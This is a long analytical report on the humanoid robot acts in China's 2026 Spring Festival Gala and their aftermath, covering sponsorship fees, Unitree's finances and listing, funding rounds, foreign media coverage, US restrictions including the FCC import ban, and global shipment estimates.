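A local government paid to co-produce a programme about its own success. It received a credit and a favourable theme but no veto, because CMG kept editorial control. This price can't be used to estimate what Unitree or Noetix paid, because the Spring Festival Gala has a far larger audience and its robot makers are companies seeking customers. If CMG uses similar confidentiality clauses with companies, that would explain why none of the four robot makers has confirmed a fee.

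### Searches, sales and rentals

JD.com put robots, including models from the show, on sale at ten o'clock on the night of the gala, with limited-time discounts. Zheng reports that robots from MagicLab, Unitree and Noetix sold out within minutes. From New Year's Eve to the fifth day of the new year, the number of users searching for "robot" rose 25-fold from the year before, and the number viewing robot products more than quadrupled.

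The jump in interest is impressive because it is measured against the 2025 holiday, when YangBOT had already made robots popular. But it does not show that sales jumped too. JD.com did not say how many robots it sold, and a shop can sell out in minutes if it has only 20 in stock. Searching is also free, while one of MagicLab's robot dogs was listed at 24,800 yuan, a lot to spend on impulse even with a discount.

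MagicLab tried to turn its act into a product by selling the panda robot dogs that had danced in Yibin, and Zheng reports that they sold well. Gu Shitao, a co-founder, said that the performance was valuable because it showed businesses what customised robots could do, and that the company was approaching tourist sites, shopping centres and event organisers. Unlike a family, these customers can earn back the price of a panda robot from visitors.

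Many people preferred to rent robots. By 12 February, four days before the gala, the rental platform Qingtianzu had more than 1,000 orders for the Spring Festival holiday, which shows that demand existed before the broadcast. The company expected more than 5,000 orders by the end of the holiday, though it had a commercial interest in a high forecast. Customers wanted robots for New Year greetings, marriage proposals and children's entertainment. China Daily also describes a surge in holiday rentals.

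Rentals are good business while the robots are a novelty. In its prospectus, Unitree warned that falling demand for short-term uses such as rentals could spread to manufacturers and set off price cuts. A rental company buys robots expecting to hire them out many times. If customers lose interest after hiring one once, the company stops buying and may sell its used robots cheaply, in competition with new ones.

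### The funding rounds of 2 March

Two weeks after the gala, Noetix and Galbot announced funding rounds on the same day. Noetix raised 1 billion yuan in a round led by Chendao Capital, which Lv (2026) describes as a subsidiary of the battery maker CATL. Galbot raised 2.5 billion yuan, with support from the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund and the state oil company Sinopec. In *Robotics Firms Get Funding Boost After Chinese New Year TV Gala*, Lv presents the rounds as a financial benefit of the companies' exposure on the show.

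Two weeks is very little time for an investor to find a company, examine its accounts and agree on a price, so the negotiations had probably started before the broadcast. The investors may, however, have known since January that the companies would appear. The companies could also have timed the announcements for when people still remembered their robots. The gala may have helped to close the rounds or raise their price, but it is unlikely to have started them.

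Lv also reports funding for three robot makers that were not among the gala's four companies. LimX Dynamics announced a $200 million round in February, almost 1.4 billion yuan at the exchange rate Lv uses. GalaXea and AI² Robotics each raised 1 billion yuan, as much as Noetix. Investors were evidently putting large sums into robotics whether or not a company had appeared in the gala.

Even so, the fee could have been worth paying for its effect on fundraising alone. A payment of 100 million yuan is 10% of what Noetix raised and 4% of what Galbot raised. If a good performance persuaded investors to pay slightly more per share, or to sign a month earlier, the company could recover the cost without selling any more robots. By August, 46 robotics-related companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026),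 so being well known was an advantage in competing for investors.

### What Unitree's accounts reveal

Unitree had to disclose its finances to list its shares, and these disclosures contain the best evidence of what the gala cost. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 rose by 68% to 423 million yuan, but its net profit fell by almost half, from 95.6 million to 50.0 million. Without one-off items such as subsidies, profit fell from 84.8 million to 40.3 million. According to the prospectus, profit fell mainly because research spending rose by 38.3 million yuan and because the company promoted its brand through "the 2026 CCTV Spring Festival Gala and other platforms", which added a large but unspecified amount to its selling expenses. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) reports the same explanation.

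This confirms that Unitree spent heavily on the gala, but not that it paid 100 million yuan. The reported range of 60 to 100 million yuan would equal 3.5% to 5.9% of its 2025 revenue of 1.7 billion yuan, which a fast-growing company could afford. But a fee of 100 million yuan would be twice its net profit for the first quarter of 2026.

A rough calculation shows that such a fee is possible. Unitree's revenue grew by 172 million yuan. At its 2025 gross margin of 60%, that would have added about 103 million to gross profit, the money left after paying for the products. But profit before tax fell by 59 million, so other costs must have risen by about 162 million. Research costs rose by 38 million, so selling, administration and everything else account for the remaining increase of roughly 124 million.

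A gala bill of 60 to 100 million yuan fits into that gap. The estimate would be lower if the gross margin had fallen, and the gap also includes promotion on other platforms and any increase in office costs. Unitree might have recorded part of the gala's cost in 2025. Later figures are consistent with the estimate. 中国商报's *财报“不好看”，宇树科技股价下跌！* (2026) reports that selling expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 230 million yuan, up from 76 million a year earlier. A fee of 100 million would account for about two-thirds of the increase. A fee of several hundred million, paid in cash and recorded as a selling expense in 2026, would exceed the total.

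To earn back 100 million yuan, Unitree would have to sell roughly 1,000 to 2,000 more humanoids than it would have without the gala. The higher number is for G1s sold at the JD.com price of 84,900 yuan, assuming a 60% gross margin. The lower number is based on the company's average revenue per humanoid in 2025, about 158,000 yuan. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and Wang Xingxing told Zheng that the target for 2026 was 10,000 to 20,000. The gala would pay for itself if it caused even a fairly small part of that growth.

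### The listing of 19 August

Unitree began preparing to go public well before WuBOT. Caixin Global's *Robots Take the Stage at China's Spring Festival Gala* (2026) dates its first filing to July 2025, and a funding round that June had valued it at 12.7 billion yuan. The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted its application on 20 March 2026, 32 days after the gala, according to Caixin Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026). The exchange's listing committee approved it on 1 June, 73 days after acceptance, according to 张's *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (2026).

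Unitree priced its shares at 150.80 yuan each, according to the official notice in 中国证券报 (2026), and institutional investors had applied for about 2,760 times the number initially set aside for them. Selling 40.4 million shares at that price would raise about 6.1 billion yuan before costs, compared with the 4.2 billion Unitree had planned to raise.

The share price then moved wildly.

| Date in 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Multiple of the issue price |
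|---|---|---|
| 19 August, opening | 1,100.00 | 7.3 |
| 19 August, close | 845.00 | 5.6 |
| 18 September, close | 514.98 | 3.4 |
| 15 October, lowest price | 404.03 | 2.7 |
| 29 October, close | 662.39 | 4.4 |
| 30 November, during trading | 818.25 | 5.4 |

*鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元* (董 and 任, 2026) compares Unitree with the other companies that listed in August. All 15 with at least 20 days of trading had fallen in price since their first day. Unitree's first-day gain of 460% was only the third largest, behind a materials company and a laser company that few television viewers would recognise. That gain therefore probably reflected investors' demand for new technology shares at least as much as Unitree's fame.

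Unitree's share price reached its low on 15 October, according to Zhang Yiyi (2026) in *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan*. It recovered sharply in the following weeks. 胡's (2026) report on a rally on 9 November, *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元*, mentions a planned joint venture with a state oil group and Apple's robot research using Unitree's G1, but not the gala. *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (东方财富网, 2026) gave the price on the afternoon of 30 November as 818.25 yuan, which made the company worth about 331 billion yuan. Someone who bought at the opening price in August was still down by about a quarter.

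In late October, investors were paying 465 yuan for every yuan that Unitree had earned over the previous year, compared with an average of about 39 for makers of general equipment, according to Yicai's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Third-quarter revenue had risen by 70%, but net profit had fallen by 17% because the company was spending far more on AI models and engineers. Buyers at this price were betting that humanoids would become a huge market and that Unitree would lead it. Unitree warned that the industry was at an early stage and that the company's valuation could fall.

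The listing also affects whether the gala was worth its price. Unitree sold its new shares for 150.80 yuan each, and 100 million yuan comes to about 2.5 yuan per new share. If the gala raised the issue price by 1.7%, the appearance would have paid for itself on the day of the sale. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but the possibility of it explains why a company about to list might gladly pay a fee that looks reckless beside its quarterly profit.

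### Did the gala cause the gains?

Unitree's growth after its YangBOT appearance seems to be the best evidence of the gala's commercial value. Its revenue grew from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion in 2025, and its humanoid sales rose eightfold. Sixth Tone, citing Chinese media, reports that state-linked orders increased and that the exposure helped the company's plans to list. According to Caixin, Unitree paid no direct fee for the appearance.

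But Unitree was growing very fast before YangBOT. Its revenue rose by almost 150% in 2024, when its humanoid sales went from 3 million yuan to 107 million. In its prospectus, the company attributes the 2025 boom to a worldwide surge of interest in embodied intelligence that began early in the year. YangBOT contributed to that surge in China, along with other factors such as government support and rapid technical progress.

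Comparing sales at home and abroad helps to separate these causes, since few foreign customers watch the gala. Unitree's sales outside China grew 3.4-fold in 2025, from 216 million to 732 million yuan, while those inside China grew 5.5-fold, from 172 million to 944 million. If domestic sales had grown only as fast as foreign ones, they would have been about 360 million yuan lower. This difference is a rough estimate of the combined effect of everything that helped Unitree more in China than abroad, including YangBOT, subsidies and state orders. The dance could have caused a good part of the difference, but it could hardly have caused most of the company's growth, because foreign sales more than tripled without a comparable boost. The comparison isn't perfect, since clips of YangBOT also reached viewers abroad.

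WuBOT was a better performance, but sales did not jump in the same way afterwards. Readers can calculate Unitree's quarterly revenue from its prospectus and later results.

| Quarter | Revenue in 2025 (million yuan) | Revenue in 2026 (million yuan) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 251 | 423 | 68% |
| April to June | 525 | 729 | 39% |
| July to September | 391 | 665 | 70% |

Growth was slowest in the first full quarter after the gala. That growth was measured against very strong sales in the same months of 2025, which YangBOT may have helped. Some customers may also have ordered in spring and received their robots in summer. But if WuBOT had caused a rush of orders, growth should have been faster in at least the spring figures. The prospectus lists cooling enthusiasm for the industry among the reasons for slower growth in the first quarter, when the gala took place. The performance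 may have kept sales from slowing further, but these figures can't show whether it did.

Agibot provides another test because it did not take part in the gala. It staged its own show, Agibot Night, a week earlier. Gasgoo's *2026 Spring Festival Gala* reports that more than 200 robots performed 12 acts, including a magic trick with the actor Huang Xiaoming. Agibot avoided CMG's fee but still paid for the show, though Gasgoo calls it a "zero-cost solo production". In the first half of 2026, Agibot shipped more humanoids than Unitree, according to two research firms cited by Yicai.

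A company could evidently lead the market without appearing in the gala, as Agibot did. But Agibot also spent money on a TV-style spectacle and had been among the leaders in shipments before February, so its success doesn't show that publicity is useless. Shipment rankings can also depend on which robots count as humanoid. Unitree's own figure of 5,500 for 2025, for example, leaves out two-armed robots on wheels.

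The way companies got onto the show also makes it hard to tell whether the gala caused their later success. If a place cost anything like 100 million yuan, only companies that already had large sales or generous investors could afford one. CMG also needed robots that would not fall over on live television, which ruled out weaker engineering teams. The companies most likely to appear were therefore already the most likely to succeed in 2026, and they would probably have done well without the gala. The fairest comparison would be with companies that were good enough for the gala and willing to pay but narrowly missed a place, but CMG has not named any.

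## The message abroad and the response to it

CMG also showed the gala abroad. Its international arm, CGTN, said in a press release that it used platforms in 85 languages and worked with more than 3,500 media outlets in over 200 countries and regions. CGTN has television channels in only five languages, so it must have used websites, social media accounts or radio services for most of the 85.

Two days later, Chen Nan reported in China Daily that nearly 4,000 overseas outlets had broadcast the gala, 37.95% more than the year before, which implies about 2,900 in 2025. Her figure is higher than CGTN's, but it ought to be lower, because it covers only outlets that broadcast the gala, while CGTN's covers those that broadcast "and report on" it. Late additions might explain the difference. Both figures come from state media, and neither measures how many people watched. An outlet that showed a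 thirty-second clip may count the same as a channel that carried the whole gala.

The only figure for the foreign audience is "tens of millions" of views for livestreams on overseas social media. Even if each view came from a different person, that would be a small fraction of the 677 million total viewers CMG reported.

The gala included stars whom foreign viewers would recognise, such as the American singer John Legend, the French singer Hélène Rollès and the Irish group Westlife. Lionel Richie sang with Jackie Chan in Yiwu. But people abroad who saw the robots probably saw them in short clips. That night, Unitree posted about WuBOT in English on X, which China blocks, so the post was clearly meant for foreigners. Al Jazeera English posted its own clip the next day. *Kung fu, backflips and bots* (2026), an article in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, embedded both posts. Someone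 who watches only a clip sees armed robots doing kung fu but misses the songs, the minority children and the grandmother.

### Policy, message or spectacle

Reuters treated the show mainly as industrial policy. One version of its report opens with Beijing's strategy for manufacturing technology. Another, *Humanoid Robots Spotlighted in China's Big New Year's TV Gala* (2026), opens more sharply with "Beijing's push to dominate humanoid robots". Reuters also mentioned the "hype" around the industry and the companies' plans to sell shares. The analyst Poe Zhao told the agency that "in an early market, attention becomes a resource", which sums up why a young company would pay to appear.

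Reuters was less careful about the technology, reporting consultant Georg Stieler's view that the robots' motion control showed Unitree's focus on robot "brains". Wang Xingxing gave almost the opposite account, saying Unitree would improve mobility first and work on intelligence later.

Al Jazeera saw rapid progress in a field whose long-term potential lies mostly in industry and farming, according to *China Moves Ahead in Humanoid Robotics* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The article also quotes Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, who told the American business channel CNBC that people should "absolutely be taking these robots seriously". According to CGTN's summary, the Associated Press saw the robots' regular place in the gala as a sign of China's strength and ambition in robotics.

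The Express Tribune read the show as a message to American policymakers and investors about China's progress, and argued that the timing mattered because Elon Musk had promoted humanoids at Davos a few weeks earlier. The timing is poor evidence of such a message, because the gala always falls on Lunar New Year's Eve. Marina Zhang, who called the show a "prime-time industrial signal", noted that it came shortly before the legislature's annual meeting, but the gala precedes that meeting every year.

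CMG's distribution efforts are better evidence that it wanted foreigners to watch, but they don't show that it had Washington in particular in mind. Xinhua's English report described the robot acts as a "high-stakes national showcase", a phrase about national prestige that would suit foreign customers as well as US politicians.

Technology magazines also treated the robots as gadgets. TechRadar's *Bigger than the Super Bowl* converted their prices into pounds and dollars and gave delivery dates, which had slipped to early March for the G1 and late April for the small Bumi. It added that neither robot was breaking sales records. These accounts are compatible, and they differ largely because each outlet's readers want to know different things.

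### Foreign praise, quoted back

The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN then published a round-up of foreign coverage from AP, the American network CBS, the Spanish newspaper El Español, Reuters and Britain's Independent under the heading "Global media hails China's robot showcase".

According to CGTN, Reuters saw progress in "AI decision-making" in the drunken boxing, as well as in how the robots worked together and got up after falling. The report Reuters distributed mentions coordination and recovery from falls but not AI decision-making. The addition matters because decision-making was the ability WuBOT demonstrated least, and CGTN's version makes it look as if an independent news agency had vouched for it. CGTN also described Reuters as seeing a "window into China's industrial policies", with no mention of dominance or hype.

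CGTN credits The Independent with the idea that China is betting on automation to offset an ageing population, which is very close to a sentence in the Reuters report. British newspapers often run agency copy, so two of the five foreign comments could both come from Reuters.

CGTN drew a conclusion from El Español's coverage that the newspaper's praise did not support. El Español called the change since 2025 a "veritable revolution" and noted that the G1 was already on sale in Spain. CGTN presented the G1's arrival in Europe as a "tangible and immediate" result of the gala. But the G1 was already on sale, so the show can't have brought it to market, and Unitree's foreign sales had more than tripled the year before.

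The round-up also credits all four companies with "flawless martial arts routines", although only Unitree's robots performed any. It calls the other three companies Magic Atom, Galaxy General and Songyan Power, literal translations of their Chinese names, so the writer probably drafted the text in Chinese and did not check the companies' English names.

Science and Technology Daily stretched its material differently. After Knuhtsen's comments on the gala, it quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called the progress of Chinese technology companies "remarkable" and "amazingly fast". Altman was talking about many fields, including AI, and said that Chinese firms were near the frontier in some areas. Nothing in the quotation suggests that he had watched the gala. The article then moved on to China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and a Nature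 editorial that welcomed it.

CGTN's press release for the gala was based on even less evidence. It reported that the kung fu had "amazed overseas netizens", but it is dated the day of the show and quotes none of them. The release reached foreign news sites through a commercial distribution service. The Australian news agency AAP carried it with a notice that AAP had no part in the content.

The robots had improved greatly, and foreign analysts said so without prompting from CGTN. But the round-ups are useless as a measure of foreign opinion because their editors left out the doubts.

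### Germany and Australia

The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, visited Unitree in Hangzhou on 26 February, ten days after the gala. The German Federal Chancellery's account of the day describes a demonstration of the company's humanoids and a visit to Mercedes-Benz in Beijing. TechNode's *German chancellor visits Unitree Robotics in Hangzhou to explore tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the G1 and H2 boxed, danced and did martial arts, and that Wang Xingxing spoke of his hopes for the German market. China Daily's *From robotics to synergy of strategies, wider Sino-German cooperation sought* (2026) reports that Merz saw the same martial arts act as the gala's viewers, though it mistakenly describes the performers as four-legged.

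Officials plan a head of government's trip well in advance, so the gala probably didn't put Unitree on the itinerary, but it did give the company a famous act to perform. In CGTN's *Unitree Robotics CEO* (2026), Wang said the visit highlighted the world's attention to Chinese robotics. Such a visit is better evidence of that attention than comments from anonymous netizens.

Merz was less enthusiastic about Chinese industry in general. DW (2026) reported that at the end of the visit he told reporters in Hangzhou that some of China's production capacity was a problem for Europe because it far exceeded demand. He wasn't talking about humanoids in particular, but Chinese planners had themselves warned of too many similar robots, and a country with more robots than buyers will look for customers abroad. A German manufacturer could reasonably see the demonstration as both an offer and a threat.

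In Australia, the academic Marina Zhang drew policy conclusions directly from the gala. She argued that the country needed rules on who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm, security checks on suppliers before their robots enter hospitals, ports or aged care, and a less fragile supply of parts. She recommended that Australia back specialised robots for mining, farming and care, where it already has some strengths, rather than compete with China in general-purpose humanoids. She treated the robots as a product that Australians may soon want to buy and need to regulate.

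### American measures against Chinese robots

American politicians were worried about Chinese robots months before WuBOT. In May 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the administration to examine robot makers' alleged support for the Chinese military, according to The Star's *US sounds alarm over China's humanoid robots amid security concerns* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post. *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery*, a submission by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, shows that the Commerce Department was already investigating robot imports in 2025. The Humanoid ROBOT Act, a bill to keep Chinese humanoids out of federal agencies, dates from November 2025, according to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*.

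The gala entered the debate on 17 March 2026, at a House hearing with Unitree's name in its title. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data, told lawmakers that the video had gone viral because people compared it with the previous year's shuffling dance. "This year, they're doing karate," he said. "That is the speed of this competition." Yu Lei had wanted Chinese viewers to make the same comparison, but Fenkell used it to argue for an American response.

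Fenkell used the dance to introduce his case, but his written testimony, *Statement by Max Fenkell* (2026), makes the case without mentioning the gala. He argued mainly about data, estimating that China had about 90% of the commercial market in robot training data and produced it 60% more cheaply than American companies could. These estimates come from Scale, which sells data.

At the same hearing, Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics, an American competitor of Unitree, cited reports that soldiers had used Unitree robot dogs armed with machine guns in exercises in Cambodia. He also warned that an attacker who took over a robot could photograph a factory or wreck its assembly line, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's summary, *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026). The summary omits Fenkell's remark about the gala.

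Soon afterwards, on 26 March, two senior senators, the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or operating Chinese ground robots. In *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026), Cotton's office justified the bill by saying that companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party and the military were selling robots to American laboratories, universities and others. The bill would also bar federal funding connected with such robots, according to KSL's *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots*.

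In early June, House members from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would start a security review of humanoids and robot dogs and could block imports, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A different GUARD Act, which would bar the Pentagon from buying Chinese humanoids, was part of the defence bill that the House passed on 22 July, according to a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List*. Four senators instead proposed a commission on how America could compete better in robotics, as described in the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, McCormick, Heinrich, Young Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish National Commission* (2026).

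On 8 June the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it believes help the Chinese military, along with Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) gives a total of 188 companies. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, the Pentagon had moved to expand the list in February but then withdrew the document without explanation.

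### The import ban of 28 July

The strongest measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment. Most electronic devices need its authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks, which bars new models from authorisation. The FCC can't make such a decision alone, according to its fact sheet (2026). A group of security agencies convened by the White House sent it a formal finding on 27 July, and the FCC's public notice (2026) concludes that the law then required the commission to act.

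The ban applies to robots made in any foreign country, not just Chinese humanoids, unless the Pentagon approves them. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that it covers even many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, because the weight threshold is only 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms). Factory arms fixed to the floor and robots with more than 65% American components by value are exempt. People can keep the robots they own, and shops can continue to sell models that are already authorised. The ban doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, which the bills in Congress would cover.

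Unitree can therefore keep selling the existing G1 but probably can't sell its successors without an exemption. Ma (2026) reports in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* that the company warned investors of this three days later. K&L Gates adds that makers can update the software of authorised robots but need a separate waiver to change the hardware. Changes like the stronger motors and new hands that Unitree gave its G1s for the gala could require one.

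According to K&L Gates, the security agencies cited actual incidents. One was a flaw found in early 2026 that exposed cameras, microphones and maps in thousands of household robots. Another was a possible backdoor found in foreign-made robot dogs in April 2025. The agencies also cited an attack, published in September 2025 and reportedly affecting Unitree robots, that let an intruder take over one robot and use it to look for others nearby. This raised the prospect of a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots that automatically takes over more.

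These are good reasons for security tests, and a mobile robot with a camera should face stricter tests than a laptop. They are weaker reasons for banning a whole category by place of manufacture, because a robot built in Ohio can have the same software flaws. The agencies' other argument, that America shouldn't depend on foreign supply chains, is a better reason for the ban and also the one that helps American robot makers most.

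China's commerce ministry said the US ban on Chinese and other foreign-made humanoid robots "severely damages" economic relations and threatened countermeasures, according to The News International's *China threatens retaliation against US humanoid robot ban* (2026). The foreign ministry "firmly opposed" the ban, according to CNA's *China accuses US of suppression over humanoid robot ban* (2026). Ford (2026), in *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*, expected it to shut Chinese makers out of the American market.

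### Did the gala invite the ban?

Intertek's *Robots Threaten National Security*, a short post on the testing company's blog, links the ban to the sword routine, calling it unsurprising after the "karate-kicking" robots shown earlier in the year. The post gives no evidence for the link.

The best evidence linking the gala to the decision comes from congressional hearings. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of supportive statements, Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics attributed the decision to months of calls from industry and Washington experts, including four congressional hearings in five months. Fenkell had used the gala at one hearing in that period, so it gave supporters of restrictions a striking and timely example. However, neither the statements the FCC collected nor its fact sheet mentions the gala.

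Other facts suggest that the ban would have come anyway. The letter from the select committee, the Commerce Department's investigation, the first bill and two of the three security incidents all date from 2025. The FCC had already put foreign drones on the same list in December 2025 and foreign routers in March 2026, and it added power inverters, which convert electric current, on the same day as robots. At a hearing in July, the head of a trade association argued that "the same PRC playbook used for drones is now aimed at robotics" (IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026)). The comparison with drones explains the ban much better than the gala does.

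The gala may still have sped up the ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post in March that Americans felt a mixture of "admiration and fear", but he expected no major policy change in the near term. The ban came four months later. The hearings, the lobbying and the new flaw in household robots could also explain why it came sooner than he expected.

The same clip can attract a customer and alarm a competitor, so showing strength also risked inviting restrictions. The display was worthwhile for China if it did more good than harm. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told Chan Ho-him in AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) that the ban removed an important future market but would not materially slow China's humanoid industry, which has a large manufacturing base at home and other countries to sell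 to. Three weeks after the ban was announced, Unitree's shares opened at more than seven times their issue price, so investors don't seem to have panicked. China would probably have lost the US market anyway, and the gala accounts for only a small share of that loss.

The restrictions may also slow American robotics research, as Chinese analysts quoted by Ma argued. The analysts have an obvious interest in saying so, but Cotton's office itself complained that American laboratories were buying these robots. The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that may enter for research and development from 4,000 to 40, according to K&L Gates.

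### Robots at the Shenzhen summit

Robots featured in Chinese diplomacy again in November 2026, when Shenzhen hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). Marina Zhang considered the choice of city a deliberate reminder of China's technological strength. Xinhua's *Emerging technologies showcased at media center of APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2026) shows journalists trying smart glasses and a virtual studio in a display that also covered uses of robotics. Robots were thus part of the publicity around the summit, a smaller role than performing for the leaders.

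After February, the message shifted from performance to work. A Xinhua report in Russian offered the world, and APEC economies in particular, "Chinese solutions" in embodied AI. It described a 6,000-square-metre "robot school" in Shenzhen where companies train and test machines for homes, elderly care, shops and electronics factories. Guangming Online's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026), also from Xinhua, featured Guo Yandong of AI² Robotics. The emphasis on work suits trading partners better than sword routines do, particularly after the American ban made other export markets more valuable.

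Xinhua's *In Shenzhen, a glimpse into the future of Asia-Pacific AI cooperation* (2026) still begins with a robot-fighting contest, run by the local company EngineAI. Afterward, a Malaysian researcher joked that one of the fighters might guard an orchard. Yao Qiyuan, a co-founder of the company, took the idea seriously and said that robots could harvest oil palm fruit and pollinate durian trees once they walk and balance well enough. This applies Wang Xingxing's argument that stability comes first to foreign markets. A harvesting robot would also have to find ripe fruit and cut it down without damaging it, and a fighting contest tests neither skill.

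## What humanoid robots do off the stage

Robot makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, though the two counts come from different research firms. Most of these robots went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and visitor attractions. Factories and warehouses are buying more, but companies have published very little about how well the robots work there.

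### Counting the robots

The figure of 13,000 comes from Omdia, a London research firm. Its January ranking, reported by TechNode (2026), put Agibot first with 5,168 robots, Unitree second with 4,200 and UBTech third with 1,000. These three Chinese companies therefore accounted for about 80% of the world total. The next three companies in the ranking were also Chinese, according to an article on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

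Other estimates of China's total share fall on either side of Chang and colleagues' 90%. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites an estimate of about 85% from the bank Barclays, while the research firm IDC (2026) expected 95%. IDC also counted more robots, about 18,000, according to CGTN.

Agibot and Unitree can both claim to be the largest maker of 2025. Unitree put itself first in its prospectus, with more than 5,500 robots. But the two companies sell different machines. Unitree's humanoid range excludes wheeled models, as shown in saranormous (2026), an English translation of the prospectus. Robotics Press' *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025* divides Agibot's total into about 3,588 two-legged robots and 1,412 mobile manipulators, which have arms on a moving base. If that split is right, Unitree led easily in legged robots.

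Unitree's count of 5,500 is higher than Agibot's 5,168 even with the mobile manipulators included, so the definition doesn't settle which company shipped more. Omdia ranked Unitree second because it estimated the company's shipments at only 4,200, two months before Unitree filed its prospectus. By June, according to Chan, Omdia credited both companies with more than 5,000. Unitree therefore has the better claim to first place in 2025 shipments, if its own count is accurate.

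Agibot clearly led in the first half of 2026, but shipment totals for that period vary even more. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports the lowest total, from Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) published a higher one, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) report far higher counts from two Chinese industry bodies.

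| Who counted | Shipments, January to June 2026 | Agibot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide | 9,700 | More than 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | More than 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 by Chinese makers | Not given | Not given |
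| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | More than 40,000 by China | Not given | Not given |

The figure of 40,000 is hard to believe unless it uses a much broader definition of a humanoid. By Counterpoint's count, Agibot and Unitree together shipped about 16,700, and the next largest maker, Galbot, shipped about 1,100. To reach 40,000, all the other companies would have had to ship more than 22,000 between them, but Counterpoint's fifth-largest maker shipped only 650.

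Unitree's accounts provide a rough check on the research firms' counts. Its revenue for the half-year was about 1.15 billion yuan. Humanoids brought in 52% of its main revenue in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. If that share held, they brought in about 600 million yuan in the half-year. That comes to 85,000 yuan per robot on Counterpoint's count and 120,000 on IDC's, compared with an average price of 166,400 in 2025. Unitree has been cutting prices, and its cheapest humanoid starts at 29,900 yuan, so either count is possible, though IDC's implies a smaller fall in the average price.

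The investment bank Morgan Stanley underestimated this growth. It first forecast 14,000 humanoids for China in 2026, then raised the figure to 28,000 in January and 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026).

The January forecast was out of date by the autumn. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). According to IDC, customers in China bought about 78% of all humanoids in the first half of the year, while Chinese companies made 95%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) confuses the two shares by reporting that China "shipped" the 78%.

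Multiplying Counterpoint's total by Chinese buyers' share gives about 30,000 humanoids delivered in China by the end of September. To reach Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000, Chinese customers would need to receive another 20,000 in the fourth quarter, compared with about 12,500 in the third. If the forecast includes exports, Chinese makers need to ship only about 14,000 more, slightly fewer than they shipped in the third quarter.

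### Who buys them

Unitree had to disclose to the stock exchange what kinds of customers bought its robots. Research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and commercial uses such as demonstrations and displays brought in 17.4%, according to *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). The remaining 9% came from industry. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* gives the same figure for research and education.

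Robots that guide visitors around companies accounted for roughly 50% to 70% of the industrial revenue, according to Live in the Future, a newsletter that quotes the prospectus. If that range applies to the same nine months, factory work and inspection produced only 3% to 4.5% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. That would be 16 to 27 million yuan, or the price of 100 to 160 robots.

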